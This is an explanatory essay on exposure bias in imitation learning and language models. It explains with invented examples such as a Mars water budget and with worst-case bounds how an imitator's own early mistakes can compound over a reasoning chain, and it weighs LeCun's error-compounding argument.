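# How an imitator's own reasoning steps can lead it into unfamiliar states (exposure bias)

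## Imitating human reasoning one step at a time

Exposure bias is a mismatch between how people train a text-generating model and how they use it. The model learns to continue text that humans wrote, but in use it must continue its own text, including any mistakes. The name comes from work on translation, summarisation and image captioning, where the mismatch led to clumsy sentences. The consequences can be more serious when the text is reasoning that ends in a decision. Some AI safety researchers would like machines to imitate human reasoning step by step, in the hope that a chain of human-like steps will lead to a conclusion a human might have reached, but exposure bias is a reason to doubt that it will.

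### Chains, states and imitators

A reasoning chain is a question followed by a sequence of written steps that ends in an answer or decision. The state is everything the writer can see when writing the next step, namely the question and all the steps so far. If q is the question and a₁, a₂, … are the steps, the state before step t is sₜ = (q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁). The next state is just the old state with the new step appended, whereas a robot's next observation also depends on the physics of its surroundings.

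An imitator is a system that has learned to produce the step that a human, called the expert, would produce in a given state. The simplest way to build one is behaviour cloning, which collects the expert's chains of steps, cuts them into pairs of a state and the step that followed, and fits a model to predict the step from the state. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) formulates this fitting as minimising the average of −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the model gives to step a in state s. The penalty is large when the model gives a low probability to the step the expert took. Every state in the average comes from a chain the expert wrote.

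A language model is an imitator of this sort, but it works in smaller steps, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For any text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, either the most probable or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities. The program then appends the token to the text and runs the model again, so the model's output becomes part of its next input. This repeats until the model produces an end marker.

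During training, by contrast, the model predicts the next token at each position in a human-written text. The training procedure compares the prediction with the human's token, then adds the human's token to the context whether or not the model predicted it. This method, called teacher forcing, dates back to Williams and Zipser (1989). It uses data efficiently because a single text provides a training example at each position. It is also equivalent to behaviour cloning. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) treats the context as the state and the next token as the action, and shows that with a suitable measure of error, the objectives of teacher forcing and behaviour cloning differ only by a constant, so minimising either gives the same model. Results about imitation in robots and driving games therefore apply to text to the extent that their assumptions hold there.

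### Why copy the steps

An unprecedented problem has no tried decision for an imitator to copy. For example, planners have drawn up water budgets for a settlement on Mars, but no crew has yet lived on one, so there is no record of which budgets turn out well. The problem may still break into steps that people take every day, such as looking up how much water a person uses, allowing for losses, multiplying by the number of days, and adding a reserve. An imitator that had learned such steps from ordinary cases could in principle apply them in sequence to a new one.

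The non-profit research organisation Ought has argued for this. Its *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts supervising outcomes, in which developers adjust a system until its results score well, with supervising process, in which they ask whether each piece of the work is the right thing to do. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood, even though they had not watched a series of similar telescopes unfold. Outcome data are hard or impossible to get for multi-decade forecasts and policy questions, so Ought proposes breaking such tasks into short ones that make sense on their own and that humans can demonstrate. It concedes that optimising directly for results would almost always do better on any single metric, so its argument is strongest for tasks that have no metric to optimise.

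Imitating human reasoning steps may also be safer than optimising for a score, which can lead a system to raise the score in ways nobody wanted. In an earlier talk, Ought (2018) argued that a system imitating these steps could reach a bad outcome only through a sequence of steps that humans endorse. Ought called this a better starting point but "far from a guarantee". Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a broader claim in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examine six arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate humans would threaten human extinction, and hold that all six are flawed. Even if they are right, an imitator could still reason badly.

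The 2018 talk also describes a possible way to gather the data. A person receives a question in a "workspace" and may answer it, make notes on a scratchpad, or pass sub-questions to other people, each of whom works in a separate workspace for perhaps fifteen minutes. People ordinarily rely on much that they never write down, so a record of their steps would leave out part of what produced those steps. Short, isolated sessions keep people from building up unwritten knowledge of the problem, so the written state contains nearly everything they reason from.

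Some experimental evidence suggests that copying an expert's reasoning steps helps on new problems, though so far the experts have been computer programs. Yang and colleagues trained models to find their way through mazes, using demonstrations from a search algorithm that spreads out from the start until it reaches the goal and then traces the route back. A model that cloned only the algorithm's moves failed on every maze with a new layout. A model that also cloned the intermediate stages of the search, and generated them itself before moving at test time, succeeded on all of them. Copying the procedure made the difference, and the result shows that a model can work from steps it generated itself without going wrong. But a search algorithm leaves an exact log of a few kinds of operation, in which each stage follows from the one before, and human reasoning leaves no such orderly record.

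### A water budget for Mars

Suppose an imitator has learned from many chains of human reasoning about budgets, supplies and expeditions, and someone asks it how to provide water for the first settlement on Mars. The table shows a person's ten-step chain next to the imitator's. The figures are invented.

| Step | A person's chain | The imitator's chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The settlement has 40 people. | The settlement has 40 people. |
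| 2 | The next supply ship comes after 500 days. | The next supply ship comes after 500 days. |
| 3 | Drinking, cooking and washing take 25 litres per person per day. | Drinking, cooking and washing take 25 litres per day. |
| 4 | Recycling recovers 80%, so the loss is 5 litres per person per day. | Recycling recovers 80%, so the loss is 5 litres per day. |
| 5 | Over 500 days that makes 2,500 litres per person. | Over 500 days that makes 2,500 litres. |
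| 6 | The settlement needs 100,000 litres. | The settlement needs 2,500 litres. |
| 7 | With a reserve of one fifth: 120,000 litres. | With a reserve of one fifth: 3,000 litres. |
| 8 | This weighs 120 tonnes. | This weighs 3 tonnes. |
| 9 | A cargo lander carries 10 tonnes, so it would take twelve. | A cargo lander carries 10 tonnes, so one is enough. |
| 10 | Decision: send a plant to mine ice before the crew arrives. | Decision: ship all the water from Earth and send no ice plant. |

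At step 3 the imitator has written "litres per day" where a person would have written "litres per person per day". The later steps are the kind people write all the time: a fifth of 25 is 5, five litres a day for 500 days come to 2,500, and a load of three tonnes fits into a ten-tonne lander. A reader who looked at any one of them by itself would find little to object to. Yet from step 3 onwards the chain assumes both that there are forty people and that 25 litres a day is enough for all of them, which no competent person would do. That is about two thirds of a litre each for drinking, cooking and washing. The crew lands with a fortieth of the water it needs and no way to get more.

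A person handed the right-hand column after step 5 would very likely go back and correct step 3. But the imitator learned what people write after steps that people wrote, and human chains seldom contain this combination of premises, so its training included few examples of anyone making that correction. It learned from many other examples that a reserve follows a total.

### Covariate shift and exposure bias

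Covariate shift is a difference between the states an imitator was trained on and the states it encounters in use, while the right step for any given state stays the same. Exposure bias is the covariate shift that arises because a model trained on others' text must continue from its own. The Mars example includes both exposure bias and covariate shift from another source. The question itself is unusual, so the imitator faces some covariate shift at step 1, and would still face some later even if a human supplied all the earlier steps. The state after step 3 is also strange because of what the imitator wrote in the earlier steps. Training on more human chains about space travel might fix the first problem without fixing the second.

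In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) described a "discrepancy" between how text-generating models are trained and how they are used. They observed that after one wrong choice a model may be in a state unlike any in its training, where it can easily make more bad choices. A few months later, in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this discrepancy exposure bias, because the model is "only exposed to the training data distribution, instead of its own predictions". Their formulas for training and generation differ in only one symbol. Training maximises p(w | wₜ, hₜ₊₁), where wₜ is the latest word of the human text and hₜ₊₁ is a summary of the words so far. Generation uses p(w | wᵍₜ, hₜ₊₁), where wᵍₜ is the latest word the model generated.

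The idea of training a model on its own predictions is older than the term "exposure bias". Ranzato and colleagues credit Daumé and co-authors with first proposing it in 2009, and mention a similar proposal from imitation learning in 2011. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) points out that exposure bias results from how a model is trained rather than what kind of model it is, so the same model trained another way might have less of it.

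Hu and Clune (2023) ran into this problem with written reasoning in *Thought Cloning*. Their agent moved through a simulated grid of rooms, doors and keys, and before each action it generated a short "thought" in English, such as a plan to open a red door and explore. It learned from the thoughts of a hand-coded solver, which the researchers produced by translating the solver's internal states into sentences. An early version of the agent did well in training but often failed in tests, where it alternated between wrong plans without trying anything else. Hu and Clune attributed this to teacher forcing: the agent had always been given perfect thoughts during training, so it had never practised recovering from an incorrect one. When they gradually replaced the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training, performance improved dramatically. They were describing a fix made during development,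 not a controlled experiment, but the failure is what we would expect from exposure bias.

Another of their results is harder to interpret. The trained agent was close to perfect even on the hardest tasks when it was given the solver's thoughts at test time, but not when it used its own. Exposure bias may explain part of that gap. Some of it surely comes from tasks where the agent could not have found the right plan even if it had made no earlier mistakes.

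### Chain length and per-step error

Two quantities recur in the theory. The chain length T, also called the horizon, is the number of steps, which is ten for the water budget. The per-step error ε is the probability that the imitator departs from the expert at one step, averaged over the steps of a chain and measured on the expert's states. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) uses these symbols. A strict count of departures is awkward for text because two people seldom word the same step identically. Arora and colleagues therefore compare probabilities. They define the error at a step as the expected value of log(o/p), where o is the probability that the expert gives to the next token and p is the probability that the model gives to it. This error is zero when the model's probabilities match the expert's.

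It matters that ε is measured on the expert's states, because ε then doesn't show how a mistake affects later steps. To measure ε on the water budget, a tester shows the imitator the person's first two steps and marks its third. The tester then replaces that third step with the person's own, which includes "per person", and marks the imitator's fourth. Tested this way, the imitator gets nine steps out of ten right. When it continues from its own steps instead, it makes the same single mistake and reaches the opposite decision.

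A low error rate ε is good evidence about how an imitator behaves until it first takes a step the expert wouldn't, because until then it is in states that the expert could have produced. It doesn't measure how the imitator behaves after that. Ross and colleagues report that, in the worst case, the expected number of mistakes over a chain of T steps grows as T²ε rather than Tε. Their remedy, DAgger, is to ask the expert for the right step in the states that the imitator itself reaches.

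## What makes an intermediate state unfamiliar

Once an imitator has written a step that a person would not have written, it continues from an unfamiliar state. "Unfamiliar" can mean that nobody has written that exact text before, which is true of nearly every state in a person's chain of reasoning as well. It can also mean that a person would be unlikely to write the text, that the training data do not cover states of its kind, or that people have no settled response to it. A state can have one of these properties without the others, and they give very different reasons to distrust the next step.

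### New text

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) measured how many of the word sequences in a text were absent from a model's training data. In human-written test articles from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, 6% of two-word sequences and 31% of three-word sequences were new. Models trained on the same collection produced fewer new short sequences (2–3% and 17–22%), but almost all of their sequences longer than six words were new. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) reports that many of the long sequences that one model, Pythia-12B, did copy were boilerplate from software licences and standard code.

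A perfect imitator would also write new text constantly. If it gave each next step the same probability as people do in every state, it would produce each whole chain as often as they do. Its chains would be as new as theirs and just as good. In the water budget for Mars, the person's sound chain is as new as the imitator's flawed one, so newness alone is harmless.

### Improbable text

Low probability alone is a poor warning that a chain of reasoning is unfamiliar. If each step of a ten-step budget has twenty equally good wordings, the chance of any particular version is one in 20¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. A better warning is that a chain is much less probable than human chains of the same length usually are.

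Even then, the text may be improbable for a harmless reason. A water budget in rhyming verse would be far less probable than an ordinary one, yet its arithmetic could be faultless. The imitator's flawed budget reads like normal prose and went wrong by leaving out two words. The probability of a text reflects both its style and its content, but the next step should depend mostly on the content.

### States the data do not cover

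*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) measures coverage as the imitator's probability of reaching a state divided by the expert's. If this ratio never exceeds some number C, then every state the imitator reaches is at least 1/C times as common in the expert's chains as in the imitator's. If the imitator reaches a state that the expert never does, the ratio is infinite, and the expert's chains will contain no example of what to do there, however many are collected. A small C also helps limit error growth. When each wrong step is easy to correct, the paper's bound on the extra errors grows as CTε rather than T²ε.

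Let h(a|s) be the probability that a human takes step a in state s, and m(a|s) the probability that the imitator does. For written reasoning on a given question, the ratio is the product of m(a|s)/h(a|s) over the steps written so far.

Suppose the imitator omits "per person" with probability 1 in 100 and people do so with probability 1 in 1,000. The ratio of the imitator's probability to a person's is then 10. Suppose also that at each later step, the imitator carries on from the wrong figure with probability 0.95, while a person does so with probability 0.1, because most people would notice the error and correct it. Each such step multiplies the ratio by 9.5, so it reaches 95 after one more step, about 900 after two and about 8,600 after three. The ratio grows even at steps that look ordinary, because a person would usually have gone back to correct the error.

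Ratios for exact texts are too strict, since a model can apply what it learned from similar states to a new one. We can instead compute the same ratio for a kind of state. If 1 in 1,000 human chains contains an uncorrected unit error, and 1 in 20 of the imitator's chains does, the ratio is 50. Whether that is a problem depends partly on the amount of data. A million human chains would include about a thousand such errors, while a thousand chains would include about one. It also depends on which states the model treats as similar, which nobody can tell from the text.

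*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) notes that experts who visit every state may be rare, and that behaviour cloning can make arbitrary mistakes in states the expert's data do not cover. The data do not rule out these mistakes, but the model may still generalise correctly.

### States without a settled human response

*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that if an imitator meets situations that have zero probability in the expert's data, those data cannot identify what the expert would do there. Even so, the expert may have a clear response. Almost any engineer who read the flawed water budget up to step 5 would correct step 3, so more data could fill that gap.

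For other states, there is no definite human response to collect. Suppose a chain of reasoning has reached the question of how much risk the first crew may accept on behalf of crews not yet born. The answers would depend on whom we asked, how we worded the question and how long we gave people to think. Disagreement alone doesn't prevent imitation, because if 60% of people would write one step and 40% another, an imitator can reproduce those proportions. But if the proportions change with the wording, or if nobody could take in the state, as with a million words of notes, then "the step a human would take" has no definite meaning, and neither does closeness to it. A state can have this problem even when the data cover it well, because people have written a lot about questions they never settled.

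### Familiar steps in unfamiliar states

A step can be a likely continuation of a state, or prefix, that people almost never produce, so h(a|s) is high even though the human probability of s is low. The steps that follow the slip in the water budget are an example.

Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car that learns from a human driver when to brake and when to accelerate. A driver who is braking is usually still braking a moment later, so the previous action predicts the current one very well, and a car that relies on it scores well on recordings of the human. But if the car then brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. Each action follows naturally from the one before, but the recordings contain hardly any cases of a car braking on an open road for no reason. A human driver would notice and release the brake.

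### The divergence on human states and on the imitator's own

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In state s, the divergence from the human's next-step probabilities to the imitator's is

KL(h‖m) = Σ h(a|s) log[h(a|s)/m(a|s)],

where the sum runs over all possible next steps a. It is zero when the two agree, and large when the imitator gives little probability to steps that humans often take. Reversing the roles of h and m gives a different number, which is large when the imitator often takes steps that humans rarely take.

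Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, show how the divergence between whole chains splits into a sum over steps. Write H for the probabilities of whole human chains and M for those of the imitator's chains. Then

KL(H‖M) = Σₜ E[KL(h‖m) in state sₜ], averaging over states in human chains;

KL(M‖H) = Σₜ E[KL(m‖h) in state sₜ], averaging over states in the imitator's chains.

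Behaviour cloning minimises the imitator's divergence from the human, summed over human states, and a test on held-out human chains measures this sum. But the imitator's performance in use depends on the divergence in states it wrote itself. Computing that requires the human's probabilities in those states, which human chains don't provide. Zhao and colleagues could compute it because their "expert" was a larger language model, which gives probabilities for any text.

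The two formulas differ both in the source of the states and in the direction of the divergence, and Zhao and colleagues point out that one can choose these separately. A small invented example shows how much each choice matters. A chain has ten steps, and a slip can happen only at step 1. A person slips with probability 0.001 and the imitator with probability 0.1. As long as the slip stands, a person corrects it at the next step with probability 0.9, and the imitator does so with probability 0.01. In all other states the two have identical probabilities. With natural logarithms, the sums over the ten steps are:

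| Source of the states | From human to imitator, KL(h‖m) | From imitator to human, KL(m‖h) |
|---|---|---|
| Human chains | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| The imitator's chains | 3.40 | 2.29 |

The divergence is 0.10 on human chains, an average of 0.01 per step, and 2.29 on the imitator's own chains, about 22 times as large. Reversing the direction of the divergence doesn't explain the gap, because KL(h‖m) on the imitator's states is even larger, at 3.40. The imitator can't correct a slip, but human chains so rarely contain an uncorrected one that this adds only 0.004 to the 0.10. If we lengthen the chains to 100 steps, the divergence stays at 0.10 on human chains but rises to about 14 on the imitator's.

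Nine out of ten of the imitator's chains in this example contain no slip. A small total error on human states limits how often the imitator's chains can differ from human ones, but not how far they stray when they do.

The timing of a departure also matters, because an early one affects every later state. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) bounds the divergence between the imitator's states and the expert's by a weighted sum of the imitator's departures from the expert at each step, measured on the states the imitator visits. Earlier steps get more weight, and in a chain of ten steps the first counts ten times as much as the last.

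Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model to match a larger one on mathematics problems, using prefixes written by either the larger model or the small model itself. For the same number of training steps, using the small model's own prefixes gave average accuracy 1.80 percentage points higher than using the larger model's, and 3.55 points higher when the training responses ran to 4,096 tokens. The gains are modest, but their increase with length is what we would expect if the mismatch builds up along a chain.

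### The argument for imitating step by step

The hope that an imitator will reason like a human rests on an argument with two premises:

1. In states like those in its training data, each of the imitator's steps is close to a human's.
2. The imitator's own chain stays among such states.

Conclusion: the whole chain is close to human reasoning.

Tests on held-out human chains can support premise 1 but provide no evidence for premise 2, because the imitator never continues from its own steps during such a test. The argument also needs "like" to mean the same thing in both premises. If it only means "made of ordinary sentences", premise 2 is nearly always true, but then the flawed water budget counts as like the training data, and tests on human chains no longer support premise 1. If it means "well covered by the training data", premise 1 has good support but premise 2 becomes doubtful. Even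 when both premises hold, small differences at each step can add up over a long chain.

Premise 2 is false if the imitator takes a step that people seldom take and then fails to return to a state they would recognise. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, blame teacher forcing for such failures because it gives the model no practice at recovering. They also claim that outside the training data a model's behaviour "inevitably degenerates into hallucination". This is too strong, because if premise 2 is false, we lose this reason to expect human-like steps, but the model might still produce them.

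Premise 2 can also fail when the imitator has made no mistake. A reasoning chain may need more steps than any demonstration had, or the imitator may reason in a medium where its inputs can take values that never occurred in training.

### Chains longer than any demonstration

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested models on reasoning chains with a number of steps they hadn't seen in training. The problems applied two operations to short strings of letters. One replaced every letter with the letter thirteen places later in the alphabet, and the other moved the first letter to the end. The model wrote out the string after each operation.

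The language models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct were fine-tuned on problems with exactly two operations. On new two-operation problems, both models got every reasoning chain exactly right. With three operations, LLaMA3-8B got none right and Qwen3-14B-Instruct got 0.26%. Both also scored zero on single-operation problems, so the extra chances for error in longer chains don't explain the failures. A three-operation problem becomes a two-operation problem after one correct step, so a person who could do two operations would have little difficulty with three.

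In one of their examples, a model applied a familiar step in the wrong place. It had trained only on chains that replaced the letters and then moved the first one to the end. Asked to replace the letters of HUSP twice, it correctly wrote UHFC. It then correctly moved the first letter to the end, as in all its training chains, and answered HFCU. The task called for a second replacement instead, which would have given HUSP.

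This result counts against premise 2 only indirectly. The unfamiliarity came from a question that required something absent from the demonstrations, not from the model's own earlier errors. The training was also extremely narrow, whereas human reasoning varies in length. When the researchers mixed problems with different numbers of operations, performance followed the mixture. In a related experiment on unseen combinations of operations, the models generalised quickly once such cases made up only 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. In practice, a little coverage may be much better than none.

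The paper's theory also supports a weaker conclusion than the experiments might suggest. It bounds the expected loss on test problems by the training loss plus 2BΔ and a term for limited data. B is the largest possible loss, and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. Once Δ reaches one half, 2BΔ is at least B, so the bound gives no information. The theory explains why nobody can guarantee success on unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't predict that models will fail on them.

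### Reasoning in words and in vectors

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and computes another vector to get the probabilities for the next token. When it reasons in words, it chooses a token and uses that token's vector as its next input. In latent reasoning, it skips choosing a token and feeds the computed vector back in directly. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that switches between the two modes.

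They argue that exposure bias is worse in latent reasoning, where each step is a vector. When a model reasons in words, a mistake changes which token comes next, but that token still belongs to the vocabulary the model trained on. A vector can take any value, so even a small deviation gives the model an input it never saw in training, and the error affects each later vector over tens or hundreds of steps. They conclude that errors in words "cannot compound in the input space". This is true of single tokens, but a sequence of familiar tokens can still be an unfamiliar state. Every word in the flawed water budget is in the vocabulary, and its errors still compounded.

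Their experiments are consistent with the argument but don't test it in isolation. The model solved 73.8% of the problems in MATH500, a set of math questions, before it trained on its own latent vectors. Afterwards it solved 84.2%, about the same as a version trained to reason only in words (83.8%). But this stage was also the first to train the main model together with the component that produces the vectors, which may account for part of the gain.

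*Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, though with puzzles rather than human reasoning. Its model proposes a complete sudoku solution as a table of probabilities, then repeatedly takes that table back as input and revises it. When trained the usual way, on tables from a single pass, the model solved 32.6% of very hard puzzles. With more passes its proposals settled, often on wrong solutions in which it had grown more confident. When the researchers instead trained it on tables from its own repeated passes, leaving the rest of the training objective unchanged, it solved 99.2%. On mazes the same change raised the rate only from 96.2% to 98.0%, so the harm from this mismatch between training and use varies widely between tasks.

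Zou and colleagues also altered the vectors of their finished system, whose larger version normally solved 88.2% of the MATH500 problems. Replacing each vector with that of the nearest token, which puts every input back in the vocabulary, lowered the score only slightly, to 87.2%. Adding random noise twice as large as the vector lowered it to 70.2%. The system had already trained on its own imperfect vectors, which may have helped it cope with noise. Replacing its vectors with ones it had produced for a different problem lowered the score to 48.6%. The model routinely handled vectors of this kind, but these carried the content of another problem.

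## How errors can grow with the length of a chain

After its first wrong step, an imitator may recover at once or go wrong at every remaining step. We can't predict which from its error rate on states that humans reached, so the theory of imitation learning starts with the worst case.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that an imitator's total error can grow with the square of the chain's length. Suppose each step has a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 if it contains a wrong figure and 0 if it doesn't. If the imitator's per-step error on the expert's states is ε, its expected total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

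The proof assumes for now that a person always writes the same next step in a given state. Suppose a person and the imitator answer the same question separately. Until they first disagree, they have written the same text, so both are in a state that the person reaches. Let εₜ be the probability that the imitator departs from the person at step t of the person's own chain. The probability that their first disagreement comes at step t is then at most εₜ. Since ε is the average of the T values εₜ, the probability that the two chains differ anywhere is at most their sum, Tε. If the chains never differ, there is no extra cost. If they do, the imitator's chain has T steps with a cost of at most 1 each, so the extra cost is at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

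The last part of the argument overstates the possible error, since it counts all T steps as wrong even if the chains separate near the end. A disagreement at step t can affect only that step and the T − t steps after it. If the error rate is the same ε at every step, summing over the steps gives εT(T+1)/2, or about half of T²ε. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, count only the steps after the disagreement and get εT(T−1)/2, which also grows quadratically with T.

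People don't always write the same next step. *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, by Syed and Schapire, allows the expert to vary, and proves the T²ε bound for an imitator whose probabilities exactly match the expert's in all but a fraction ε of the expert's states at each step. For an imitator that always takes a single fixed step in each state and disagrees with the expert's actual choice with probability ε, the paper guarantees only that the loss is at most 2√ε·T², which for ε = 0.0001 is 200 times T²ε. Part of the difficulty is that disagreement may be harmless. If a person picks at random between two equally good steps, an imitator that always picks the same one will disagree half the time and lose nothing. For an expert who is close to optimal, the paper proves another bound, 4εT³ plus the amount by which the expert falls short of the optimum. The 4εT³ term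 shrinks in proportion to ε, but grows with T³ rather than T².

### Misreading the question

An imitator can do as badly as the T²ε bound allows. Suppose a question gives quantities in gallons, and the first step must decide whether these are American gallons or the larger imperial ones. Every later step uses that choice. The imitator chooses wrongly with probability Tε and otherwise writes exactly what a person would write. Its error rate is Tε at the first step and zero at all the others, so the average is ε.

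All T steps now contain wrong figures with probability Tε, so the expected number of wrong steps is T²ε. For a ten-step chain with ε = 0.001, the imitator misreads the question once in a hundred attempts and then gets all ten steps wrong, an average of 0.1 wrong steps per chain. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be 0.01.

Ross and Bagnell constructed an example with the same arithmetic. As Ross and colleagues report it, the imitator's total cost is (1 − εT)J(π\*) + T²ε, where J(π\*) is the expert's total cost. The imitator does as well as the expert with probability 1 − εT and incurs the full cost of 1 at every step with probability εT. If the expert makes no mistakes, the extra cost is exactly T²ε.

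### Kääriäinen's sequence example

The gallons example puts all the risk into one step. Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that mistakes can also grow quadratically when the imitator is equally reliable at every step. In his example, a model learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, with error rate ε. In use it has to work from its own previous item instead. Ross and colleagues give the expected number of mistakes over T steps as

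T/2 − [1 − (1−2ε)ᵀ⁺¹]/(4ε) + 1/2.

*Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017) describes a game that shows how such a formula can arise. In each round, the player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons, marked 0 and 1. In the first round, the correct button is the one that matches the picture. After that, the player should compare the picture with the last button pressed, then press 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. After one wrong press, following this rule gives the wrong answer in every later round until a second mistake reverses the first. A dropped minus sign in a long piece of algebra has much the same effect. The expert never presses a wrong button, so the demonstrations contain no examples of recovering from a mistake.

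So the player's answer is wrong whenever the number of slips so far is odd. If the player slips in each round with probability ε, independently of the other rounds, the probability of an odd number of slips after t rounds is [1 − (1−2ε)ᵗ]/2. Summing this over rounds 1 to T gives Kääriäinen's formula.

| T | ε | Expected mistakes without feedback, Tε | Expected mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Bound, T²ε |
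|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 475.5 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |

At ε = 0.01, a chain of 100 steps contains about 29 mistakes on average, compared with one if earlier mistakes didn't make later ones more likely. Reducing ε to 0.001 lowers the average to 4.7, compared with 0.1 without this feedback. The more reliable imitator makes fewer mistakes, but feedback multiplies its mistakes by a larger factor (47 rather than about 29).

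In the third row, mistakes no longer grow quadratically. Once a chain is long enough to contain many slips, an odd number of them is about as likely as an even number, so the share of wrong answers levels off at one half. The bound of 10,000 is useless here, since a chain of 1,000 steps can't contain more than 1,000 mistakes. The bound T²ε is useless whenever Tε is at least 1, because it is then no smaller than the number of steps, T.

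### How long a chain can be guaranteed to match

The bound is based on a simpler quantity, the probability that the imitator's chain never departs from human reasoning. Suppose that in every state people reach, the imitator departs with probability at most ε. It starts in such a state and stays in one until it departs. Each step therefore multiplies the probability that it hasn't departed by at least 1 − ε, so after T steps that probability is at least (1−ε)ᵀ.

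For ε = 0.001, this is about 90% at 100 steps, 37% at 1,000, and less than 0.01% at 10,000. A 99% guarantee for 1,000 steps requires an ε of no more than about 1 in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the average rate is that low, a tester would have to check roughly 300,000 independently sampled steps and find no departures.

Even that test wouldn't quite be enough, because it measures an average, and the calculation requires a limit that holds in every human state. An average of ε guarantees only that the probability of an unbroken match is at least 1 − Tε. At ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps but zero for 1,000. The gallons example shows why. In a chain of 1,000 steps, an imitator could misread the question every time, make no further departures, and still have an average error of 0.001.

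These figures limit what we can guarantee, but a chain that departs from what a person would write has not necessarily gone wrong. Some departures are equally sound ways to reach the answer, and some are errors that the next step corrects. An imitator that began every chain with a harmless phrase no person uses would always depart at step 1, yet it might still reach a human's decision every time. When the guarantee falls to 37%, we can't tell from ε alone how the other 63% of chains turn out.

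### LeCun's argument that long answers must fail

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, began using almost the same formula in 2023 for a much stronger claim, that language models cannot produce long correct answers. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) defines e as the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1−e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially towards zero as n grows. He called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still describing such models as "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the probability of a correct answer halves about every (ln 2)/e tokens, which is about 70 tokens if e is 1% and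 700 if e is 0.1%.

The same formula can also give grounds for optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for length. If each step is correct with probability p, the length of task that a model completes with success rate s is

ln(s)/ln(p).

For a success rate of one half, this comes to 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each of these improvements in accuracy is less than one percentage point, but makes the chain about ten times as long. If the model must instead succeed nine times out of ten, 99.9% accuracy allows only 105 steps. Sinha and colleagues present the formula as an illustration and say that it rests on assumptions like LeCun's.

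Miranda lists three assumptions: the error rate is constant throughout the text, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. All three are open to challenge.

The error rate is unlikely to be constant, since some steps are much harder than others. Copying out a figure may carry almost no risk, so adding more such steps need not make a chain much less reliable. If the error rate falls quickly enough from step to step, the probability of an error-free chain doesn't approach zero as the chain grows. For example, if the rate is 1% at the first step, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth of it at the third and so on, the probability stays above 98% however long the chain gets. But the rate can also rise, in which case the formula overestimates the chance of success. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as their tasks went on.

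Errors are not independent if some questions are harder than others. Suppose an imitator never errs on half of all questions, and errs with probability 0.02 at each step on the other half. Its average error rate is 0.01, so the formula predicts 37% success at 100 steps and almost none at 1,000. The true figures are 57% and 50%. Most failures happen early and on the hard questions, and the chains that survive face little further risk. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun himself conceded that independence is a strong assumption. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked in reply whether a model's training might pull it back towards the truth.

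The most important assumption here is that errors are permanent. LeCun's definition makes this true in one sense, because once a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, no continuation can turn it into a correct answer. On this reading, e is the rate of errors that cannot be corrected, not the rate of all mistakes. A chain that contains a wrong figure may correct it and still end in the right decision, and if we count that chain as correct, the wrong figure never took it outside the set. The value of e could then be far below the ordinary error rate, and testing single steps cannot measure it. If e is instead the ordinary error rate, it is easier to measure, but whether errors are permanent has to be tested by experiment.

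Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which the text is either on track or off it, leaves the track with probability e at each step, and returns with probability r. After n steps, the probability of being on track is

r/(e+r) + [e/(e+r)](1−e−r)ⁿ.

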